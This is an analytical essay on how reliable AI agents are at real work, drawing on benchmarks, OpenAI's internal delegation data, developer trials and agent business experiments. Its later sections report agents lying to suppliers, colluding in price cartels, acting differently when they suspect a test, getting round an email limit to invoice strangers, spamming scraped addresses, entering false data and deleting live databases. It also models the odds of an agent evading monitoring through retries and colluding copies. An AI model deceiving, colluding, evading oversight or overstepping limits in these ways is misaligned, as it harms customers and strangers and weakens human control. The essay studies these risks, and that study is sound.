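All three tests that Brand and Burnham compared give the agent a self-contained brief. The agent gets one set of instructions, works alone and hands in one result. GDPval and RLI supply only the files the job requires. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant and duplicate files, but someone has still worked out what the client wants and written it down. Ordinary jobs rarely come with such a brief, and they also involve revising drafts after feedback and following company policies that an outsider wouldn't know.

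For this reason, Brand and Burnham expect that even perfect scores would change jobs more than eliminate them. People would do less of the work by hand and spend more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do. Their prediction agrees with the labour-displacement view about who stays in charge, but it applies to tasks that come with a finished brief. None of the three tests can show how soon an agent will be able to write the brief.

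### Code that passes its tests

Even in programming, where software can run the code and report whether it works, tests cover only the cases somebody thought to include. The people who maintain a program also have to read the new code, fit it to the existing design and change it later. They may reject a fix that passes every test if it copies the same hundred lines into three places. The drop in scores that METR saw when it judged agents' work as a whole is consistent with this.

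An agent could write the bookkeeper a program that matches invoices to payments and gets every invoice in last month's test right. But if the agent added a special rule for the one customer who paid two invoices in a single transfer, the program would fail when another customer did the same. A reviewer who read the code would see the problem at once.

Senior SWE-bench, a benchmark hosted by Snorkel AI, is meant to hold agents to the standard of an experienced engineer. A solution counts only if it is both correct and in good taste. The best models, Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, all succeed just 34.7% of the time, which suggests that the test is too small to separate them. On a related benchmark, where agents design a code library that other agents can use, Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9%.

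These results limit what can be concluded from METR's 27-hour horizon, since it counts work that passes an objective check. The people responsible for a large program would be less likely to accept the same work unchanged. How much less likely depends on the project, since a firm that needs a script to run once has no reason to care about its style.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, the research group that employs Burnham, has tried to test agents on complete jobs from its own office. In an early attempt, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI several of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. Ho predicted that AI would no longer fail all of them by the end of the decade.

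*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger version published in October. The tasks are ones Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models have to gather the context and use the tools themselves, and Epoch holds them to the standard it expects of people. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) sums up the results for six models on 11 tasks as "not yet". The top two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each earned 65% of the marks on average.

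In November Epoch repeated the exercise with six newer models and graded the work by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, though the two roughly tie on the index Epoch compiles from many other benchmarks.

If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points in less than a month and OpenAI's gained none. In OpenAI's own tests, however, the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on GDPval v2, the company's internal successor to GDPval, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026).

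One possible reason is that a model can learn to satisfy graders without getting better at the job. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger thezvi writes that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted, and is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly. This is one commentator's impression, and OpenAI has not said that an AI graded GDPval v2. But the impression is consistent with results on RLI, where the automated judge overrated GPT-5.5 more than it did Opus 4.8.

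Most of the faults Hong found are failures of judgment. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Similarly, METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of the proposals useful.

A separate critic can help an agent improve on its first attempt, but it is less likely to help when the agent can't identify the better of two research articles. Such an agent has no basis for deciding how to revise its own article, and a critic with the same judgment will approve the same draft. At least for now, someone with better judgment has to choose between drafts.

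In a partial exception, two Claude models did as well as a contractor would have on a task analysing a data centre. Epoch sets a lower standard for contractors than for its employees, but many organisations already pay for work of that standard. Epoch's test is also small and reflects the preferences of a single research group, whose staff were in effect judging whether AI could do their own jobs. A less exacting employer might have accepted some of the work they rejected. Fable 5.2 met about four-fifths of their requirements, but anyone who wanted to use its work would first have to find out which requirements it had missed.

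## How often people step in, and what supervision costs

Suppose the bookkeeper steps in three times while her agent works through a month's invoices. She tells it that one customer paid two invoices with a single transfer, gives it permission to send the reminders, and decides that the firm will, for now, leave alone a customer who is disputing a bill. All three count as interventions, but only the correction about the transfer reflects badly on the agent.

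That correction was a rescue, because the agent would have failed without it. The firm required her approval for the reminders because it wants a person to consent before letters go out in its name, and it would want this even if the agent were flawless. Her decision about the disputed bill was direction, meaning she chose the agent's goal.

Only rescues measure unreliability. If the firm dropped its rule about reminders, the number of interventions would fall by a third even though the agent was no better. If agents became perfectly dependable, rescues would disappear, but people could still insist on approving and directing the work. As models improve, people will therefore have less control through rescues, but they can keep control through approval for as long as they are willing to spend time on it.

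Rescues are also hard to count, because that requires knowing what the agent would have done if left alone. It might have spotted the combined transfer itself two steps later. To find out, someone would have to run the same task with and without a person watching, which companies rarely do with ordinary work. Their records usually show only how often people intervened, which includes interventions the agent didn't need and leaves out the times it needed help and nobody noticed.

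### What OpenAI found among its own researchers

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives unusually detailed figures on how the company's own researchers used coding agents for real work from January to July. Success rates generally rose over those months, but the agents still needed a lot of steering, especially on more complex tasks. In the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

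In the same report, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The two findings are compatible, because a system that works under human direction can still need help. The announcement does not mean that agents work alone for days.

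OpenAI did not separate corrections from approvals or new instructions, so its figure of more than half doesn't show how often people rescued a task. The figure also covers only tasks that ended well, so it doesn't show how many failed tasks a person could have saved by stepping in.

OpenAI's November update, also titled *Research acceleration*, comes closer to measuring unreliability by estimating how often agents succeed on their own. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate without help rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, so agents working alone still failed about two times in three.

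Combining figures from the two reports suggests that human help at least doubled the number of longer tasks that agents completed. If unaided successes were 13% of the longer tasks in March and less than half of all successes, people must have helped agents complete at least another 13%. This estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports.

Results differ widely between kinds of work, which the averages don't show. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives success rates from August to October for broad categories, and the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds two narrower tasks to those in OpenAI's summary. Some rows in the table overlap because the broad categories include narrower tasks.

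| Work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication (broad category) | 69% |
| Analysis (broad category) | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure (broad category) | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

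The last row doesn't fit well with the theory that agents do best where a program can check the result. Inference code is the software that runs models, and engineers can test whether it works and how fast it is. Yet agents did worse at it than at communication, which no test can score. This may be because the work at the top of the table mostly produces something for a person to read, while the work at the bottom changes a large private system that has to keep working afterwards. An agent can write a decent summary of a training run without knowing the company's habits, but it needs to know them to rewrite the company's servers safely.

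People still set most of the direction for agents' work, and they still sometimes have to rescue agents. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a minimal share of what agents wrote. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) describes interviews in which OpenAI's researchers said where the main ideas behind recent models had come from. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, the researchers responsible for pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all of them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety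 monitoring still credited every idea to people. Researchers may give themselves too much credit, but they had no obvious reason to do so more in September than in November.

### How a classifier decides whether an agent succeeded

OpenAI's figures come from what it calls an agentic classifier, an AI agent that sorts cases into categories. For each task, the classifier estimates how long a person would have needed and looks for evidence of how the work turned out. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated human time and calculates each group's success rate. In September it left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

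Nobody timed a person doing these tasks. If the classifier overestimates every task's length by a factor of two, the work in the two-to-four-hour group would really take one to two hours. A consistent error like this would hardly affect the trend from March to October, but it would affect any comparison with METR's benchmark, where people were timed on many of the tasks.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes could push the success rate either way. Suppose that of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeeded, 30 failed and 30 left no evidence. The reported rate would be 40 out of 70, or 57%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 70%. The reported rate is too high if researchers tend to abandon hopeless sessions without comment, because the missing tasks are then mostly failures, and too low if they tend to take a good result and close the window.

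The classifier may also count bad work as good. The automated judge on the Remote Labor Index passed almost three times as many of GPT-5.5's projects as human evaluators did. OpenAI's classifier should do better, because it checks what happened rather than how a deliverable looks. But TechRadar reports that apparently finished assignments at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take substantial work to correct. If a researcher finds such a mistake a week later, the record of the original session may still look like a success. Lee notes that people in real workplaces can disagree about whether someone did a task well, so there may not be a right answer.

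OpenAI acknowledges that the trend is also weakened because researchers choose what to delegate, and their choices change as they learn what agents are good at. In a hypothetical case, researchers give agents only inference code in March, and the agents succeed 25% of the time. By October, the researchers have replaced 39% of those tasks with monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time. The overall success rate rises to 46%, although no agent has improved at anything. This increase is about as large as the one OpenAI reported.

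The real change in tasks was surely less extreme, and part of it may have lowered the success rate. According to the September report, researchers were giving agents longer and higher-level work, as well as more technical questions and more training runs to monitor, the two tasks at the top of the table. Sorting tasks by length partly corrects for the longer tasks, but two three-hour tasks can still differ greatly in difficulty. The published percentages probably overstate the agents' improvement somewhat. Some of the improvement is likely real, because models also improved quickly over the same months on METR's tasks, which OpenAI's researchers did not choose.

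### Minutes at work and hours on the benchmark

Naam compares METR's benchmark with the OpenAI figures and a similar chart that Google published with its Gemini Argon model. In this comparison, agents at Google reach 80% success on tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and agents at OpenAI do so on tasks that take about 16 minutes. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

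OpenAI's published percentages allow a rough check, using a logistic curve like METR's drawn through the two success rates for each month. The typical length is taken as 2.8 hours for a two-to-four-hour task and 5.7 hours for a four-to-eight-hour task, which are the midpoints on a logarithmic scale.

| Month | Success, 2–4 h tasks | Success, 4–8 h tasks | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
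|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's almost exactly, partly by luck. Sixteen minutes is far shorter than the shortest task used to draw the curve, and Naam's number includes an upward adjustment that this one lacks. Rounding in OpenAI's percentages alone could put the 80% horizon anywhere from 12 to 21 minutes in October, and from 9 to 17 minutes in March. Still, OpenAI's data reasonably support a horizon of minutes rather than hours.

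Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon is growing dramatically more slowly than extrapolations of the benchmark predict. The table supports this at 80% success, where the horizon barely moved in seven months. At 50% success, the horizon grew 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months, whereas METR's doubling time of 3.6 months would have produced 3.9-fold growth. That shortfall is much smaller than the one at 80%. The difference suggests that agents at OpenAI got better at long tasks faster than they stopped failing at short ones.

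Part of the reason may be that some real requests are impossible. If no agent could satisfy 15% of requests because they are too vague or depend on a broken tool, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, but only 59% to reach 50%. A better model can't do much about the impossible 15%, so the 80% horizon stays short while the 50% horizon grows. Naam's adjustment is meant to remove this effect, which is right if the aim is to measure the agent. For someone deciding how closely to supervise an agent, though, a failure caused by an unclear request takes just as long to deal with as any other, and a good colleague would have asked what the request meant.

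The benchmark side of the comparison is less reliable. Naam's benchmark estimates come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a rule of thumb that five points on the index double the 80% horizon, rather than from METR's measured horizons for the same models. Naam's ratios, 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure, imply estimates of about nine hours and six hours. METR's latest 50% horizon of up to 27 hours more plausibly corresponds to an 80% horizon of three to five hours. That range would reduce the gap with OpenAI's figure from 33-fold to between 11-fold and 19-fold.

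Much of the remaining gap could come from measuring different people's time. METR's task lengths mostly reflect people new to a project, who took 5 to 18 times as long as its maintainers in METR's small experiment. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long one of the company's own researchers would need, the same work would take much longer on METR's scale. Naam acknowledges an effect of up to tenfold but argues that the gap is larger. With the smaller benchmark estimate, the gap may not be much more than tenfold.

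The messiness of real work probably also explains some of the gap. The evidence that progress on real work is slow is weaker than the evidence for the gap, because it depends on the 80% horizon, and OpenAI's published percentages give only a rough estimate of that horizon. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can't show growth.

### When delegation saves time

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Let H be the time a job takes by hand, B the time needed to brief the agent, C the time needed to check its work, p the chance that the work is right, and R the time needed to repair it when it is wrong. Delegation saves time on average when

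H > B + C + (1 − p)R

The job takes the bookkeeper three hours by hand, and redoing the agent's failures takes her 36 minutes a month on average. If she also spends 15 minutes explaining anything unusual about the month and an hour checking the list, she spends 1 hour 51 minutes in total and saves over an hour.

When repair means starting again, R equals H and the condition becomes

p > (B + C)/H

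Delegating a task saves time if the agent's success rate is higher than the share of the task's usual time that a person spends on briefing and checking. At OpenAI's 46% success rate, delegating a three-hour task saves time if briefing and checking together take less than 83 minutes. At the 25% success rate on inference code, the limit is 45 minutes, and staying under it is realistic when a test quickly exposes a bad result.

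This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers rely so heavily on agents that often fail. At the company's list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000. (The service presumably costs OpenAI less to provide.) In answer to separate questions, the median researcher said they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power to keep the best coding agents for three months. Infobae adds that 27 of 28 researchers would rather work with the latest internal model than with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. Nobody had to make these trades, so the answers are better evidence of enthusiasm than of productivity.

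Fixing one wrong line in an agent's list of invoices takes a minute, but repairing a large program can take longer than writing it from scratch, because someone first has to work out what the agent did. Programmers often face this problem. A March entry in METR's *Notes* reports that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by recent agents that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. METR adds that agents might do better with more feedback from people, but giving that feedback is also a form of supervision.

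### Trials with real programmers

Estimates of B, C and R are guesswork for most jobs, but a trial that records people's total time captures all three. METR ran such a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers working on their own projects. The developers listed the tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), according to METR's February 2026 update.

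The setting was difficult for AI. People who know a program well need little time to fix it themselves, so H is small, and much of what an agent would have to know is in their heads, so B is large. They also have strict standards for what goes into their project. *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* describes two ways a participant lost time that benchmark scores don't measure. The participant repeatedly cleaned up the same simple breaches of coding conventions, and had often looked at social media while the AI worked and stayed there long after it had finished, though less so during the trial. The participant expected a bell that rings when the agent is done to recover a lot of the time lost to social media.

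The developers thought AI was speeding them up, but they were slower (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). An employer who asks staff whether supervising agents is worth the trouble may therefore get a confident wrong answer.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Bowley complains, fairly, that people had been citing the 18% as a proven productivity boost, when both intervals include no effect.

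METR believes the true gain was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and one that takes two hours with AI and 20 without. AI would cut the total from 65 hours to 47, a saving of 28%. If the developer held back the last task, the trial would show no saving.

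Other problems also made the results harder to interpret. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which METR didn't allow AI. For some developers, the quality of documentation or testing differed between tasks that allowed AI and tasks that didn't. Developers who ran several agents at once, or worked on something else while an agent was busy, couldn't say how long a given task had taken.

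METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the newer models sped developers up meaningfully, unlike those of early 2025. A speedup is believable because the known biases mostly make gains look smaller. But its size is almost unknown, and part of the evidence is developers' belief that they need AI, which the first trial showed to be a poor guide to actual speedup.

### Comparing one agent with another

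In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Bravansky and Mahamud gave every participant the same task to avoid the problem of people choosing their own. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

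This doesn't compare AI with no AI, but it may be more useful for judging how much work supervision takes, because it counts only the hours a person worked. By that measure, models released a few months apart differed by almost a factor of two in how much human effort they needed for the same result. Changes in what people delegated, the main doubt about OpenAI's trend, can't explain this difference. But the task was unusually favourable, because anyone can read a running time in seconds, so participants spent little effort deciding whether the agent's work was good.

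Surveys report larger gains from AI than the trials do. In early 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how much AI had changed their work. The median answer was that AI had made it 1.4 to 2 times as valuable and three times as fast. People who can build something in minutes build things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that isn't very important to the project. AI speeds up that task, but checking the dashboard takes time they would not have spent before.

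Company data show the same difference between code output and productivity. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa argued from standard economic assumptions that this implied individual researchers were more than twice as productive. If their productivity only about doubled, then about six-sevenths of the extra code did not turn into extra productivity, though someone still had to be responsible for all of it.

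### One supervisor and many agents

A person who supervises one agent spends much of the time waiting, so running several at once is the obvious way to get more from supervision. In October, OpenAI researchers each ran an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. An agent-workday is eight hours of continuous work by an agent. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth ran at least 16.

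At 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, a researcher who only supervised would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of agent work. In May, agents ran for about four hours a day per researcher, so one person could in principle have watched everything they did. OpenAI's researchers also have their own work to do, so they presumably spend much less than ten minutes reviewing each hour's output. The amount of agent work has grown much faster than any measured fall in how often agents fail.

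The number of agents one person can keep running depends on how often each one needs rescuing and how long each rescue takes. If each agent needs rescuing once an hour and each rescue takes 15 minutes, one person can keep at most four running, with no time left to check results or decide what to do next. If agents needed rescuing only every two hours, the same person could run eight, as long as rescues still took 15 minutes. But METR expects rarer failures to be harder to fix, and if each rescue took half an hour, the limit would still be four.

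As agents get better, checking their work also starts to look like a waste of time. Suppose the bookkeeper needs 30 minutes to check each piece of work, and an error she misses takes the firm ten hours to sort out later. If the agent succeeds 80% of the time, a check that catches every error saves two hours on average, four times as long as the check takes. At 98%, it saves only 12 minutes on average, less than the 30 minutes it takes. A firm that counts only hours would stop checking once the agent passed 95%, even though about one result in 20 would still be wrong.

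This calculation depends as much on the time lost to an error as on how often errors occur. If a missed error wastes 100 hours, checking is worthwhile until the agent succeeds 99.5% of the time. A firm that has only seen errors that waste ten hours has no way of knowing that it should have kept checking for those that waste 100.

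## Whether unreliable agents can still threaten human control

In late 2026, agents often fail at long, open-ended work. These failures justify the labour-displacement view's conclusion that agents can't take control away from people, but only for some kinds of harm.

Unreliability is most likely to stop an agent when its project is long and people would resist it. Suppose an agent set out to gain lasting control of a company's computers against the owners' wishes. Every step would have to work and go unnoticed. If each step works 99% of the time and people notice 2% of steps, the agent gets through one step 97% of the time, 100 steps 5% of the time, and 200 steps 0.2% of the time. The risk of being noticed therefore compounds just as the agent's errors do, and detection is harder to undo. An agent can often repair a failed step, but once people have seen what it is doing, they can change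 the passwords or turn it off. METR's tasks include no opponent who does this, so success rates on them probably overstate an agent's chances.

### When an agent can try again

Some harmful acts need only one success, and the agent can repeat the attempt. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of m attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)^m

which is pass@k applied to something nobody wants. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance and 50 attempts give 92%. The bookkeeper would never keep an agent that failed 19 times in 20, but that agent would very probably get past a barrier that let it try 50 times.

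This calculation assumes that failures go unnoticed. Suppose that after each failed attempt there is a probability d that people notice and stop the agent for good. The chance that it succeeds within m attempts is then

p(1 − r^m) / (1 − r), where r = (1 − p)(1 − d)

With p at 5% and m at 50, the results are:

| Chance that a failed attempt gets the agent stopped | Chance of success within 50 attempts |
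|---|---|
| 0% | 92% |
| 1% | 80% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% | 5% |

When one failure exposes the whole effort, retries don't help the agent. Even weak monitoring protects people a lot. Catching one failure in ten protects them slightly more than making the agent five times less likely to succeed on each attempt, which would only lower its chance of eventually succeeding from 92% to 39%.

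The attempts also have to be independent. An average of 5% could mean that the agent's method works on one target in 20 and never on the others. Trying the same target 50 times would then be no better than trying it once, but trying 50 different targets would still succeed at least once 92% of the time. Agents' results on METR's tasks are closer to this pattern, since most sets of repeated runs were all passes or all failures. Retries are therefore more dangerous where there are many targets, as in fraud against the public, than against a single well-guarded system.

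Running many copies has mixed effects. Fifty copies that each try once have the same 92% chance as one agent trying 50 times, but they can all finish before anyone reacts to the first failure. Copies of one model also share its blind spots, so they may all make the same mistake. If they work together in secret, each copy adds to the risk of discovery. With a 2% chance of exposure per copy, the chance that at least one of 50 exposes the others is 64%.

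The table sorts some harms by these conditions. The last column is a judgement, not a measurement.

| Harm | Steps that must go right | Usual cost of a failed attempt | Protection from unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying data by mistake | None, because the error is the harm | Does not apply | None |
| Fraud or spam aimed at strangers | Few | Very little, since there is always another target | Weak |
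| Getting past a restriction that nobody monitors | Few | Very little until someone reads the logs | Weak |
| Getting past a closely monitored restriction | Few | Exposure | Strong, if people act on the alarm |
| Taking and keeping control of an organisation | Many, against resistance | Exposure and countermeasures | Strongest |

### A simulated vending machine

Long unsupervised trials show what an agent does after something goes wrong. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025), who founded the AI safety testing company Andon Labs, had language models run a simulated vending machine. An agent started with $500, paid $2 a day for its spot, and had to email wholesalers, stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. A person who did the same job once, for five hours, finished with a net worth of $844.

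Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218, more than twice as much, but in its worst run it ended with $476 and sold nothing. Every model had runs that broke down. Most of these began when the agent received an email giving a delivery date and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived, a mistake a person would have fixed by checking again in the afternoon. In one run, Sonnet announced that the business had closed, found that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. In another, an o3-mini agent spent about 1,300 messages typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. Backlund and Petersson found no sign that full memory explained the breakdowns, since Sonnet stopped making sales an average of 51 days after its memory had filled up.

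These runs support the labour-displacement view in one respect, because an agent that has declared its business dead isn't gathering money or influence. But some failing agents kept acting. Claude 3.5 Haiku wrongly concluded that a simulated supplier had kept its money without sending the goods. It threatened the supplier with legal action every day, shortening the notice it gave from 30 days to one second.

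### A shop in Anthropic's office

In early 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs held a real-world trial of the job, called Project Vend. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

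Claudius was good at finding suppliers of unusual goods and refused requests for harmful ones, but it lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied that it would keep the request in mind. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid, and for a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. After an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its staff discount, it announced an end to discount codes but was offering them again within days.

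On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with a restocking employee who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. The episode ended after Claudius worked out that it was April Fools' Day and recorded a fictitious meeting where security staff had explained the episode as a joke. Anthropic doesn't know what set this off or how Claudius recovered. Its employees noticed the problem at once, but telling the agent about it did not fix it.

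Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the business performed much better in its second phase. Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. It had software for tracking customers, could always see what it had paid for each item, and had to research prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared, and the business opened shops in New York and London. Anthropic considers the required research one of the most effective changes.

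A second agent, which Anthropic appointed as chief executive, helped less. It cut discounts by about 80%, but it approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic points out that both agents ran on the same model and shared many of its weaknesses. Any group of copies of one model would also share many of that model's weaknesses.

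People still had to intervene. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, an employee persuaded Claudius that many colleagues had backed one proposal, and Claudius ended up announcing that a staff member named Mihir was the actual chief executive. The experimenters had to take the job back from him.

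Reporters at The Wall Street Journal later tested the system in their own newsroom. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000 and ran out of money after buying a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

In these cases, Claudius gave things away to whoever asked persuasively, including authority it didn't have, but never tried to seize anything itself. This is a problem for the argument that unreliable agents are safe, because one person can exploit the unreliability of a gullible agent in charge of a budget to take what others are supposed to control. In the second phase, Claudius had no way to pay for anything, so a person had to approve each purchase. This guarded against the worst of the problem without depending on Claudius's judgement.

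### What later models changed

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* made the simulation harder. A run lasts a simulated year and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The best models no longer break down as their predecessors did, and they use their tools at a steady rate all year. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 on average. But Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much.

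Several of the new models also cheated. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it at the time, or if its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Some of the conduct in the table comes from the arena, a version of the test in which several agents run vending machines at the same location.

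| Model | Average final balance | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it had not paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined a price cartel in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers and refused refunds, but rejected collusion about 30 times |

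In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged these lower amounts. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 invented supplier bids and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. The instruction that only the final bank balance counts partly explains this behavior, but the instructions don't require lying, and the highest earner did not lie.

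The simulation may also be a poor guide to how a model would behave in a real business, because a model that suspects it is being tested may act better than it otherwise would, or just differently. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on the test, says that Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the exercise and recalled details of the original paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question, placed only small orders, and came twelfth.

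Even so, the change matters for human control. Agents in early 2025 mostly failed by losing track of their task, which also ended their pursuit of it. Agents in late 2026 still earn far less than a skilled person would, but they can pursue a goal for a simulated year and mislead people along the way.

### Failing with real money

Trials outside the simulator show that an agent can fail completely at its job and still harm people. In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs, a small research group, gave each of seven models $300, a computer, a bank account and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. The models earned nothing from customers and sent 2,797 emails. When email services cut off the agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 for sending too much, it began sending invoices through a payment company, because the company emails them to recipients itself. It billed strangers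 $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Grok 4.5 took hundreds of email addresses from a forum for job seekers and wrote to these people so often that one of them started a public thread to ask who else was getting the messages.

Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents after recipients complained, and cancelled every invoice. The agents were hopeless at running businesses, but that did not protect the people they invoiced, because sending an unwanted invoice takes one step, a failed attempt loses the agent almost nothing, and there is always another stranger to try. Qwen's agent also got around a service provider's limit. In its reasoning, the agent called this a legitimate workaround, which is worrying because nobody had asked it to test the limit.

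More recent models have shown more restraint. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rules banned unsolicited messages and human help. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least, $89 per business, by selling nothing and spending little on advertising. It filed 21 requests for human help and refused to accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon completed tasks that the others wanted to pass to a person, but it twice entered made-up birth dates and lost the most money. The sample is tiny, but the agent that needed people least was also the least successful at business and the most willing to break a rule. How often an agent needs help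 is therefore a poor measure of how far it will stay within its authority.

Andon Labs also runs a real shop in San Francisco through a Claude-based agent named Luna. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, a $100,000 budget and human employees for Luna to manage. After four months Luna was down $62,000, according to Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*. Luna had approved every request for time off, including some that left the shop without staff and forced it to close, and had posted an employee's salary in a public channel. One employee said, "I have to boss the boss more than in a normal situation." This fits the labour-displacement view well, since people still direct the work even where an agent is nominally in charge, but Luna disclosed the salary before anyone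 could step in.

### Nine seconds

The most direct harm from an unreliable agent is an error that destroys something. Replit's assistant destroyed a live database in July 2025. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes a similar case in 2026, as told by Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. On 24 April, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to the company's cloud provider. PocketOS's customers lost reservations, and some couldn't find records for people arriving to pick up a car.

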